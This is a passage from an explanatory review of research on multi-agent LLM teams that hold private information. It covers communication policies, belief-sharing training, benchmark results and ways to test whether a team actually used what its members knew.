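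Farr and colleagues and Kaman tested message gates that respond to how much beliefs have changed or differ. The tiger calculation depends on whether a message would change what the team does, and on how much that would matter. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, build this into the objective by having agents maximize their total reward minus a total penalty for their messages. They show that this problem is computationally intractable in general, but give algorithms that solve some cases with a quasi-classical structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but slower than exponential. Roughly, quasi-classical means that if an agent's action can affect what another agent learns, the second agent must also know what the first knew when it acted.

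### Choosing the same action from different evidence

Agents can sometimes coordinate without sharing everything, by calculating what their colleagues have probably seen. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, developed a method for two agents that know the same model of the task but have some unshared observations. Each agent does the following:

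1. It lists the observations its colleague might have made and not shared, with their probabilities. For each possibility, it works out which joint action would be best if the team pooled everything. This gives the probability that each joint action is the best one.
2. It selects the most probable of these if the probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the engineer sets. Otherwise, it asks to communicate.
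3. It runs through the same calculation from its colleague's side, once for each history the colleague might have, to find the probability that the colleague will select the same joint action.
4. It estimates how much better the chosen action would turn out if the agents shared their data, and communicates if the gap is too large.

The last step matters because two agents can choose the right action and still interpret its results badly afterwards.

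Applied to the outage, this method would detect the hidden profile before any agent communicated. An agent with a warning in its log is 60% sure of a network fault. It can calculate that the pooled evidence will favour "database" if at least two of the other three logs contain warnings. The chance of that is 39%, so there is a 61% chance that the team should answer "network". With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent needs 70%, so it would ask to communicate, even though all four agents agree. With a tolerance of 0.4, it would act on "network".

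Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman tested the method on two simulated robots looking for fires on a small grid. In one test, each robot had privately observed that the cell to the right was probably empty. One observation still left that cell more uncertain than the one below, so a robot that used only its own information chose to look right. With both observations, the cell below was more uncertain. The method sent both robots down without communication, as a planner with all the data would have done.

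The measured benefit was small. Over 25 runs, the team's average score, calculated using all the data, rose from −1.37 (standard deviation 0.12) to −1.31 (standard deviation 0.16), where 0 would mean no remaining uncertainty. The robots' own beliefs improved only when they also shared data; when they did, one robot's score rose from −1.55 to −1.36.

The method's main limitation is that it needs the probability of every observation in every state. An engineer could supply these probabilities for a sensor, but rarely for everything an LLM agent might read in a log. The method also has to consider every pair of histories the two agents might have, and the number of pairs grows quickly as unshared observations accumulate.

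### Learning policies by trial and error

If nobody can write down the probabilities, agents can learn their policies from practice. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* trains pairs of LLM agents this way. In addition to its language model, each agent has a small network that keeps a running summary of the structured facts available to that agent, including what its partner has told it. The language model uses this summary when choosing what to do or say.

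During training, the network must also use the summary to predict hidden facts of the task and the partner's next action. After each practice run, a program checks these predictions against the simulator's internal records. This gives the network feedback on every turn, even if the team gets its reward only at the end. A central critic estimates the team's future reward from both agents' summaries, and training makes a response more likely if it led to a better result than the critic estimated. After training, the critic and the two predictions are no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own history and summary.

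The tasks split the abilities they require between two agents. In one task, the first agent can read a simulated phone's contacts and messages but can't change anything, while its partner can make changes but can't look anything up. The first agent has to send the right phone number at least one turn before its partner needs it. The table gives answer-matching scores for the two research tasks and success rates for the others. Ordinary team training also uses a central critic but has no belief summary.

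| Task | One trained agent | Team, ordinary training | Team, belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Research across languages | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Research across sources | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a phone | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Reorganizing files | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

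Belief training beat ordinary team training on every task. Predicting hidden facts and predicting the partner's action each helped on their own. The first helped more on every task except building a bridge, where the second helped more. That makes sense, since builders working from opposite sides mainly need to know what their partner will do next.

The results are more mixed when the team is compared with a single agent. On research across languages, the team's lead of 1.3 points was well within the variation between runs. Reorganizing files suits a single agent because the work is a sequence of small steps, and a team loses time on every handover. The tests were small, with three maps for the bridge task and 13 problems for the file task. Training also needs a simulator that has access to the hidden facts, and no such simulator exists for an outage nobody has seen before.

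A language model can also design the messages without taking part in the task. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that turns each agent's observations into messages. The researchers then test, on recorded games, how well each agent could reconstruct the full state from its own observations and the messages it receives. The model revises the program twice, first to add facts that agents can't recover and then to add facts that only some of them can. Small neural networks learn to play using the finished program. In one StarCraft task, for example, a single unit can see the enemy, and the others can time their attack only if it passes on the enemy's position. The system beat earlier communication methods on several games, but reconstructing the full state may be too demanding a target,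 since the tiger calculation shows that agents don't always need the full state to choose the right action.

### Using the notation without solving the problem

Other papers on LLM systems describe the task as a Dec-POMDP, but their systems neither solve it nor learn a policy for it. The description is accurate, but theorems about optimal policies don't apply to what the agents do, so these systems have to be judged by their test results.

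Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a planner for household robots around the assumptions that language models make while reasoning. A robot looking for a cupcake might decide to search the living room because food "could be there", without comparing this with the chance that its partner has already found it. The system makes such assumptions explicit in three stages:

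1. A Planner, which is a language model, reasons about the available actions.
2. A Composer, also a language model, turns the assumptions in that reasoning into a decision tree up to three levels deep. Each branching point is an assumption that may be true or false, and each path ends in an action, which can be a message.
3. An Evaluator scores each path as likelihood × gain − cost. A language model estimates how likely the assumptions are and how much the action would help if they held. The cost depends on the distance to travel or the length of the message.

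The robot takes the action with the highest score, so it sends a message only when it expects this to be worth more than moving. The same principle applies in the tiger problem, though the robot uses rough estimates instead of calculated values.

In the first set of tests, two robots had to complete several household goals, and fewer steps were better. In the second, they had to transport ten objects. Seo and colleagues compared their system with four others that rely more on conversation. The table shows the strongest of the four for each model and test.

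| Model | Steps, new system | Steps, best rival | Objects moved, new system | Objects moved, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

With GPT-4o mini, the robots sent an average of 1.7 messages per household task, compared with 6 to 10 for the other systems. The system didn't always use less computation, and on the transport task it used 75% more tokens than the rival that used the fewest. When Seo and colleagues removed the decision tree, the robots sent almost no messages and took 46.8 steps, the same as the best rival. Much of the advantage over the systems that sent more messages may therefore come from sending fewer, with the tree saving another four steps.

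The scoring rule is also flawed because it ranks paths separately. Suppose asking a colleague would help in two scenarios that are each 30% likely, and opening a cupboard would help in one that is 40% likely, with equal gains and drawbacks. Asking has a 60% chance of helping, but the cupboard gets the higher score. Summing each action's expected gain across all paths would fix this.

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested whether conversation gives agents a more similar picture of the world. Two simulated household robots started in different rooms, and each kept a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. Some tasks needed both robots, because only one of them could clean things, fill them or switch them on. The researchers measured how much the two robots' beliefs overlapped, counting an object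 as part of a robot's beliefs if the robot had seen it or heard about it from its partner.

They compared silent robots with robots whose messages each took up a turn, and with robots that could attach a free message to any action. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | Tasks completed | Both robots chose the same action on the same target | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
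| Messages take a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

Conversation almost eliminated duplicated effort, but the robots completed fewer tasks. Messages that took up a turn also lowered the success rate for the other two models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The duplication may have done little harm, since each task allowed 10,000 simulator steps. The completion rates are also less precise than they look. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a sample of 80 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives these percentages, while a sample of 51 would fit them all.

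The content of the messages seems to have been the main problem. When sending a message took a turn, neither robot had seen 66% of the objects and places mentioned. Only 12% of mentions passed on local knowledge, meaning that the sender had seen the object or place and the receiver hadn't. Letting robots send messages without using a turn didn't help, as that share fell to 8% and robots kept repeating nearly identical status reports. In one task, both robots came to believe they had finished a job they hadn't done.

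Overall, conversation made the robots' beliefs overlap less than their observations did, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers excluded things that neither robot had seen, conversation raised the overlap by 0.19. This suggests a safeguard, which they didn't test. Each robot already has a record of what it has seen, so an ordinary program could check every message against that record and mark anything missing from it as a guess. Robots could still plan around objects they expected to find, but their partners wouldn't mistake those expectations for observations.

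## Testing whether the team used what its members knew

A team can score well without using its members' private information. In the outages that set off the alert, a team that ignored every log and always answered "network" would be right 75% of the time, not far below the 81% for a team that combined all the evidence. The two teams would give different answers in only 18% of these outages. A useful test therefore concentrates on cases where the private information changes the right answer, as in a hidden profile.

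### What to compare the team with

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | How much accuracy the team loses by dividing the evidence |
| The team's best member, working alone | Whether the team is worth having at all |
| A vote without discussion | Whether the messages helped |
| The same agents with a coordinator | What the team gains or loses by having no central planner |

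In the outage with four warnings, the best member and the vote both give "network", but one agent with all the evidence is 84% sure of "database". If the team answers "database", its members either learned something from one another or guessed.

An engineer should pick the best member by its record on other questions. In their main comparison, Pappu and colleagues pick the best member separately for each question.

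A single agent with all the evidence is a natural target, but teams can beat it, as Babu and colleagues' best-run discussions did. It therefore helps to add a fifth comparison, a team whose members each receive all the evidence and still discuss it. The gap between this team and the ordinary one shows the effect of dividing the evidence, and its gap from the single agent shows the effect of discussion.

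In all these comparisons, each system should have the same budget, and messages should count toward it. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. Yet by their figures, single agents had almost three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as decentralized teams. Their success rates were nearly the same, so the teams must have used far more tokens in total. A dollar limit that includes every agent's calls is harder to get around. If a vote without discussion costs less than a debate, the engineer can spend the difference on more votes.

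### The share of information recovered

A team's final accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are and how much the agents knew at the start. This measure allows for both:

share recovered = (after − before)/(full − before)

Here "before" is the agents' accuracy before discussion, "after" is their accuracy after it, and "full" is the accuracy of one agent with all the evidence. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on HiddenBench, the three figures are 0.217, 0.671 and 0.981, so the share is

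(0.671 − 0.217)/(0.981 − 0.217) = 0.454/0.764 = 59%

Li and colleagues use the same ratio to define strong collective reasoning, which requires a ratio above 40% and accuracy above 80% with full information.

Agents with a share of 59% may have exchanged much more than 59% of their private facts, because a task can require several facts together. If a task needs all four private facts and each has an independent 88% chance of coming up, all four come up only 60% of the time. The measure can also go above 100% or below zero, and it becomes unreliable when "full" is only slightly higher than "before", because small random changes then produce large swings.

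If agents report probabilities, an engineer can apply the same formula to log-odds. An outage agent begins at odds of 3 to 2 for "network", and the full-information answer is 3 to 16. Each additional log halves the odds, so an agent that learns about one more log has closed one third of the gap in log-odds. That one log is enough to switch its answer to "database", so scoring only the answer would give it full marks.

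### Changing one agent's evidence

A more direct test is to change what one agent knows, run the team again and see whether the team's belief changes as it should. In the outage example, a log without a warning favours "network" by 7 to 4, because such a log occurs in 70% of network faults and 40% of database faults.

| Change to the four-warning case | Correct belief |
|---|---|
| No change | 84% database |
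| Remove one log | 73% database |
| Replace one warning with a clean log | 60% database |
| Replace two warnings with clean logs | 70% network |
| Reveal that two of the logs are copies | 73% database |

Changing a single log doesn't reverse the answer here, so a test that recorded only answers would miss its effect. The engineer can ask for probabilities, or start from a case where changing any one warning reverses the answer. With three warnings and one clean log, the right answer is "database" at 60%, and replacing any one of the warnings with a clean log makes it "network" at 70%. Replacing each agent's warning in turn shows whose evidence the team uses. If the answer changes for two of the agents but not for the third, the team is probably ignoring the third.

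The evacuation task works the same way. If the dam upstream is no longer about to release water, the bridge becomes usable, and West City, which has hotels ready, becomes a reasonable choice. A team that still chose North Hill and cited the dam as its reason would be relying on something none of its members had seen.

The test needs two controls. The first is to run the unchanged case repeatedly, as well as the changed one, because language models can answer differently each time. With 100 runs of each version and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. The second is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a log. If rewording the log changes the team's belief as much as removing the warning does, the team is responding to the wording.

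Removing one agent's evidence can also have no effect because another agent holds the same evidence. If two agents have copies of the same log, the engineer should remove both to test whether the team used it. When two facts matter only in combination, removing either can change the answer completely. The effects of separate removals therefore don't give a fair division of credit among the agents.

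### Following a fact through the team

If a fact has no effect on the answer, the next step is to find where it was lost. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, did this for 73 pairs of conflicting numbers in 11 legal document reviews. They changed a figure in some documents but not in others, so that a company's revenue, for example, might differ between two files. The agents had to write a report on anything that looked like a problem, without being told about the conflicts.

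In this study, a team's lead agent assigns documents to workers and writes the report. Zhang and colleagues compared a single agent, a lead that could choose whether to delegate, and a lead that had to delegate and couldn't open the documents itself. Spending per task was about the same in all three setups. The table combines two runs for each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5), so each column covers 438 chances to catch a conflict.

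| | Single agent | Lead may delegate | Lead must delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone read each number | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both numbers reached the agent writing the report | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both numbers appeared in the report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to delegate read the most but caught the fewest conflicts. Their workers read both conflicting numbers in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. The single agent read both in 220 cases but flagged the conflict in only 71, so having all the evidence in one context was not enough.

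Workers were most likely to leave out a number when they had seen only one of the two conflicting numbers. Like the height of the river in the evacuation task, a revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker that hasn't seen the figure it conflicts with. When a single worker had read both numbers, delegating teams flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, and single agents flagged 22.5% of the same conflicts. When different workers had read them, the teams flagged 10.0% and single agents flagged 18.9%.

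When the lead received both numbers, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts if the same contributor had supplied both, but only 17.1% if they came from different contributors. The first figure may be so high because a contributor that reports both numbers has often already noticed the conflict.

These comparisons are limited because the groups depend on which documents the agents chose to read, and the workers may have split the harder conflicts between them more often. When delegation was mandatory, the lead was also banned from reading sources, so the study can't separate the two effects. The lead that could choose whether to delegate did best overall, but the two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers supplied almost none of the pairs.

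In a team without a lead, an engineer could trace facts in the same way. For each fact, the program would record whether its owner read it and sent it, which agents received it, and whether each receiver used it. There are more paths to check because every agent has to reach its own conclusion, and a fact can reach only some of the agents.

### When agents have the data but get the answer wrong

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams on tasks that mainly require calculation. A program splits a large set of data evenly among the agents, which must all submit the right answer for the whole set. The benchmark has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels that differ in how much the agents need to communicate.

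At the first level, each agent can summarize its own data and send the result to one other agent. To find the largest number, for example, each agent sends the largest number it has. At the second level, agents mainly need information from their neighbours. When computing running totals, for instance, each agent continues from the previous agent's total. At the third level, any agent's data may affect any part of the answer, as in sorting a list.

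The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated by private messages, broadcasts or shared files for up to 100 rounds. Three models were tested. Each of the 54 combinations of team size, communication method and model was run once on every task, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The table shows the average share of agents that submitted the right answer.

| Model | First level | Second level | Third level | Average |
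|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0% | 35.1% | 11.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek's average fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. On the third level, it scored zero with 50 or more.

The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0, although nobody had appointed it. In the sorting task, agents exchanged messages with almost all the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents can communicate but can't reliably combine the information they receive. Liu and colleagues call this the communication-reasoning gap.

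The clearest evidence comes from the logs of 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 28.6% of the runs, an agent received all the data it needed and still submitted a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37.2%, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough other agents. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers. A run could have more than one of these faults. Agents did sometimes fail to use data they had, but they more often stopped before collecting enough.

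Liu and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek scored 88.0% for partial correctness at the first level but 62.0% for exact answers, which they take as a sign that the agents held nearly all the information. This is weak evidence, because an agent at this level earns partial credit for an answer close to the right one. An agent that averaged the data from 95 of 100 other agents would also come close.

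A single GPT-OSS agent with all the data for a two-agent task scored 96.7% on the first level, while the team scored 82.0%. On the third level, the scores were 80.0% and 41.0%. With enough data for 100 agents, the single agent scored only 20.0% on the first level and 10.0% on the third, so much of the decline in large teams comes from the amount of data and not from coordination. The loss from dividing the data may also be larger than it appears here, because two-agent teams average 62% in this comparison but 34% in the overall results Liu and colleagues report for the same model.

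Calculating the share recovered would require a measure of what agents could do before communicating, which is missing. That measure wouldn't always be zero, because when two agents look for the largest number, one of them already has it.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1's main difficulty was getting the facts mentioned, whereas Silo-Bench suggests that the main difficulty is combining them afterwards. The results differ largely because the two benchmarks work differently.

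Silo-Bench tells its agents in their prompts that none of them has enough information to solve the task alone, whereas HiddenBench's agents don't know that they hold facts their colleagues lack. A Silo-Bench agent also has little trouble deciding what matters, because the calculation uses all its data and nothing the agents share in advance points to a wrong answer. In HiddenBench, an agent has to recognize that one ordinary-looking fact among eight is worth mentioning.

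The reasoning that follows is much shorter in HiddenBench. A leader that knows about the river and the dam can rule out the bridge in one step. A Silo-Bench agent may have to combine numbers from 100 other agents without a mistake, and it has no calculator because it can only send, read and submit. An ordinary program could do much of this arithmetic reliably, so in a deployed team these errors may be easier to fix than agents' failure to mention facts, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

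A real team can have both problems. In the outage, an agent has to know that its log is worth reporting, and then somebody has to multiply the ratios correctly. An engineer who tested only the final answer would not know whether to change the instructions or add a calculator.

### When discussion beats full information

In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams that had to agree on a single plan. In two sets of 60 tasks, a pair of agents designed a menu for two guests, and each agent had information on roughly half the ingredients. In the first set, each agent also knew one guest's scores for the dishes. In the second, both agents had incomplete descriptions of the two guests. In another 60 tasks, three agents divided up ten jobs. Each agent knew its own resources but only part of a shared budget. Plans that exceeded the available resources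 scored zero, and the rest received a percentage of the best possible score.

The baseline was one agent that received all the information and answered once. It beat discussion in all 28 menu comparisons (seven models, with and without mathematical tools, on two sets of tasks). When the task was to divide up jobs, discussion scored higher in 7 of 14 comparisons, although the differences for GLM-4.7 were too small to mean much. In these tasks one agent led and made the final decision, so the higher scores don't show that a team without a leader can beat a single agent.

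Wang and colleagues then gave every member of some teams the full information and let them discuss it. These are the scores on dividing up jobs, with tools:

| Model | One agent, full information | Team, divided information | Team, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.3 | 80.6 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 68.0 | 96.3 |

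The team with full information did best for every model, so dividing the information never helped. The team's advantage came from the chance to catch mistakes. In one failed case, the single agent calculated that a set of jobs would take a worker seven hours when only six were available, then assigned the jobs anyway. In the team, the worker objected that the plan exceeded its resources. A single agent that could review its plan several times might also have caught the error and would be a fairer baseline.

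GPT-5.1 lost points at a different stage. The agents could enter what they understood of the situation into a solver, a program that calculates the best plan for it. The solver's last suggestions would have scored 96.7, so the agents had assembled the information almost perfectly. But they never adopted its plan unchanged, and their own plans scored 76.1. Someone who saw only the final score could have mistaken this for a failure to share information.

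### Centralized and decentralized teams

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. These were the average success rates:

| Organization | Success rate | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized team | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 4.4 |
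| Centralized team with some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification figures from the tokens in the agents' transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures don't mean that independent agents gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails 53.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues also define a ratio of failure rates. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is 1.18 for independent agents, 0.98 for decentralized teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. On this evidence, a coordinator makes little difference to how often a team fails overall, even if it reduces wasted work.

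The result for independent agents isn't evidence against voting either. An extra program joined their outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so nothing in the process could correct a mistake.

Results varied widely around these averages, including gains in financial analysis and losses in the planning game. Most reliably, teams helped less when a single agent already did well. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent's success rate was above an estimated threshold of about 45%. This threshold may not apply to teams whose members hold information that nobody else can get.

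Teams can also mix centralized and decentralized organization. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) split problems into parts and sent some to a centrally planned group and the rest to a decentralized one. They tried 15 settings, from fully centralized to fully decentralized, with the same model and the same five agents. In five of six comparisons, a mixed setting had higher average accuracy than both extremes.

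That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 13 of the 15 settings were mixed. If the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a mixed one would score highest 87% of the time, or in about five of six comparisons. To show that mixing helps, Peng and colleagues would need to choose a mixed setting using one group of questions and test it against the two unmixed settings on another.

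### Coding agents that share a repository

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies now deploy teams of coding agents. Some teams have no coordinator, and their agents choose their own tasks and edit the same repository, the shared store of a project's files.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of one to five agents on small coding projects, each with 20 parts. They expected the gain in speed to follow Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

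speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time, and *s* is the number of agents. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if *p* is 90%, but only 1.2 times as fast if *p* is 20%. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the teams broadly followed this pattern. They gained a lot of speed on projects whose parts were independent, and almost none when most parts depended on earlier ones. When the agents chose their own parts, they ran into problems also seen in networks of computers, such as conflicting edits and time lost to communication.

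These experiments measure speed, and a team can be fast without pooling what its members know. Every agent in a shared repository can read the same files, so an agent's local knowledge is mainly what it has learned but not written down, such as why an earlier fix failed.

A company's account of agents that built a working program without a central planner can show that the approach is feasible, and it may describe problems that no benchmark includes. But it can't show that the agents shared what they knew, because the program's tests may have guided each agent separately. A failed test gives the same information to every agent that runs it. Readers also can't tell whether organizing the agents this way helped unless the account compares them with a single agent or a coordinated team given the same project and budget. The account covers only one project, and companies have more reason to publish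 successes than failures.

An engineer could add a simple test to such a project by giving one agent a requirement that appears nowhere in the repository, for example that dates must work in a particular time zone. Several of the other agents' tasks should depend on the requirement, and the team shouldn't be able to see the final test for it. If the other agents' parts meet the requirement, but don't when the engineer repeats the project without telling any agent about it, the knowledge must have spread.
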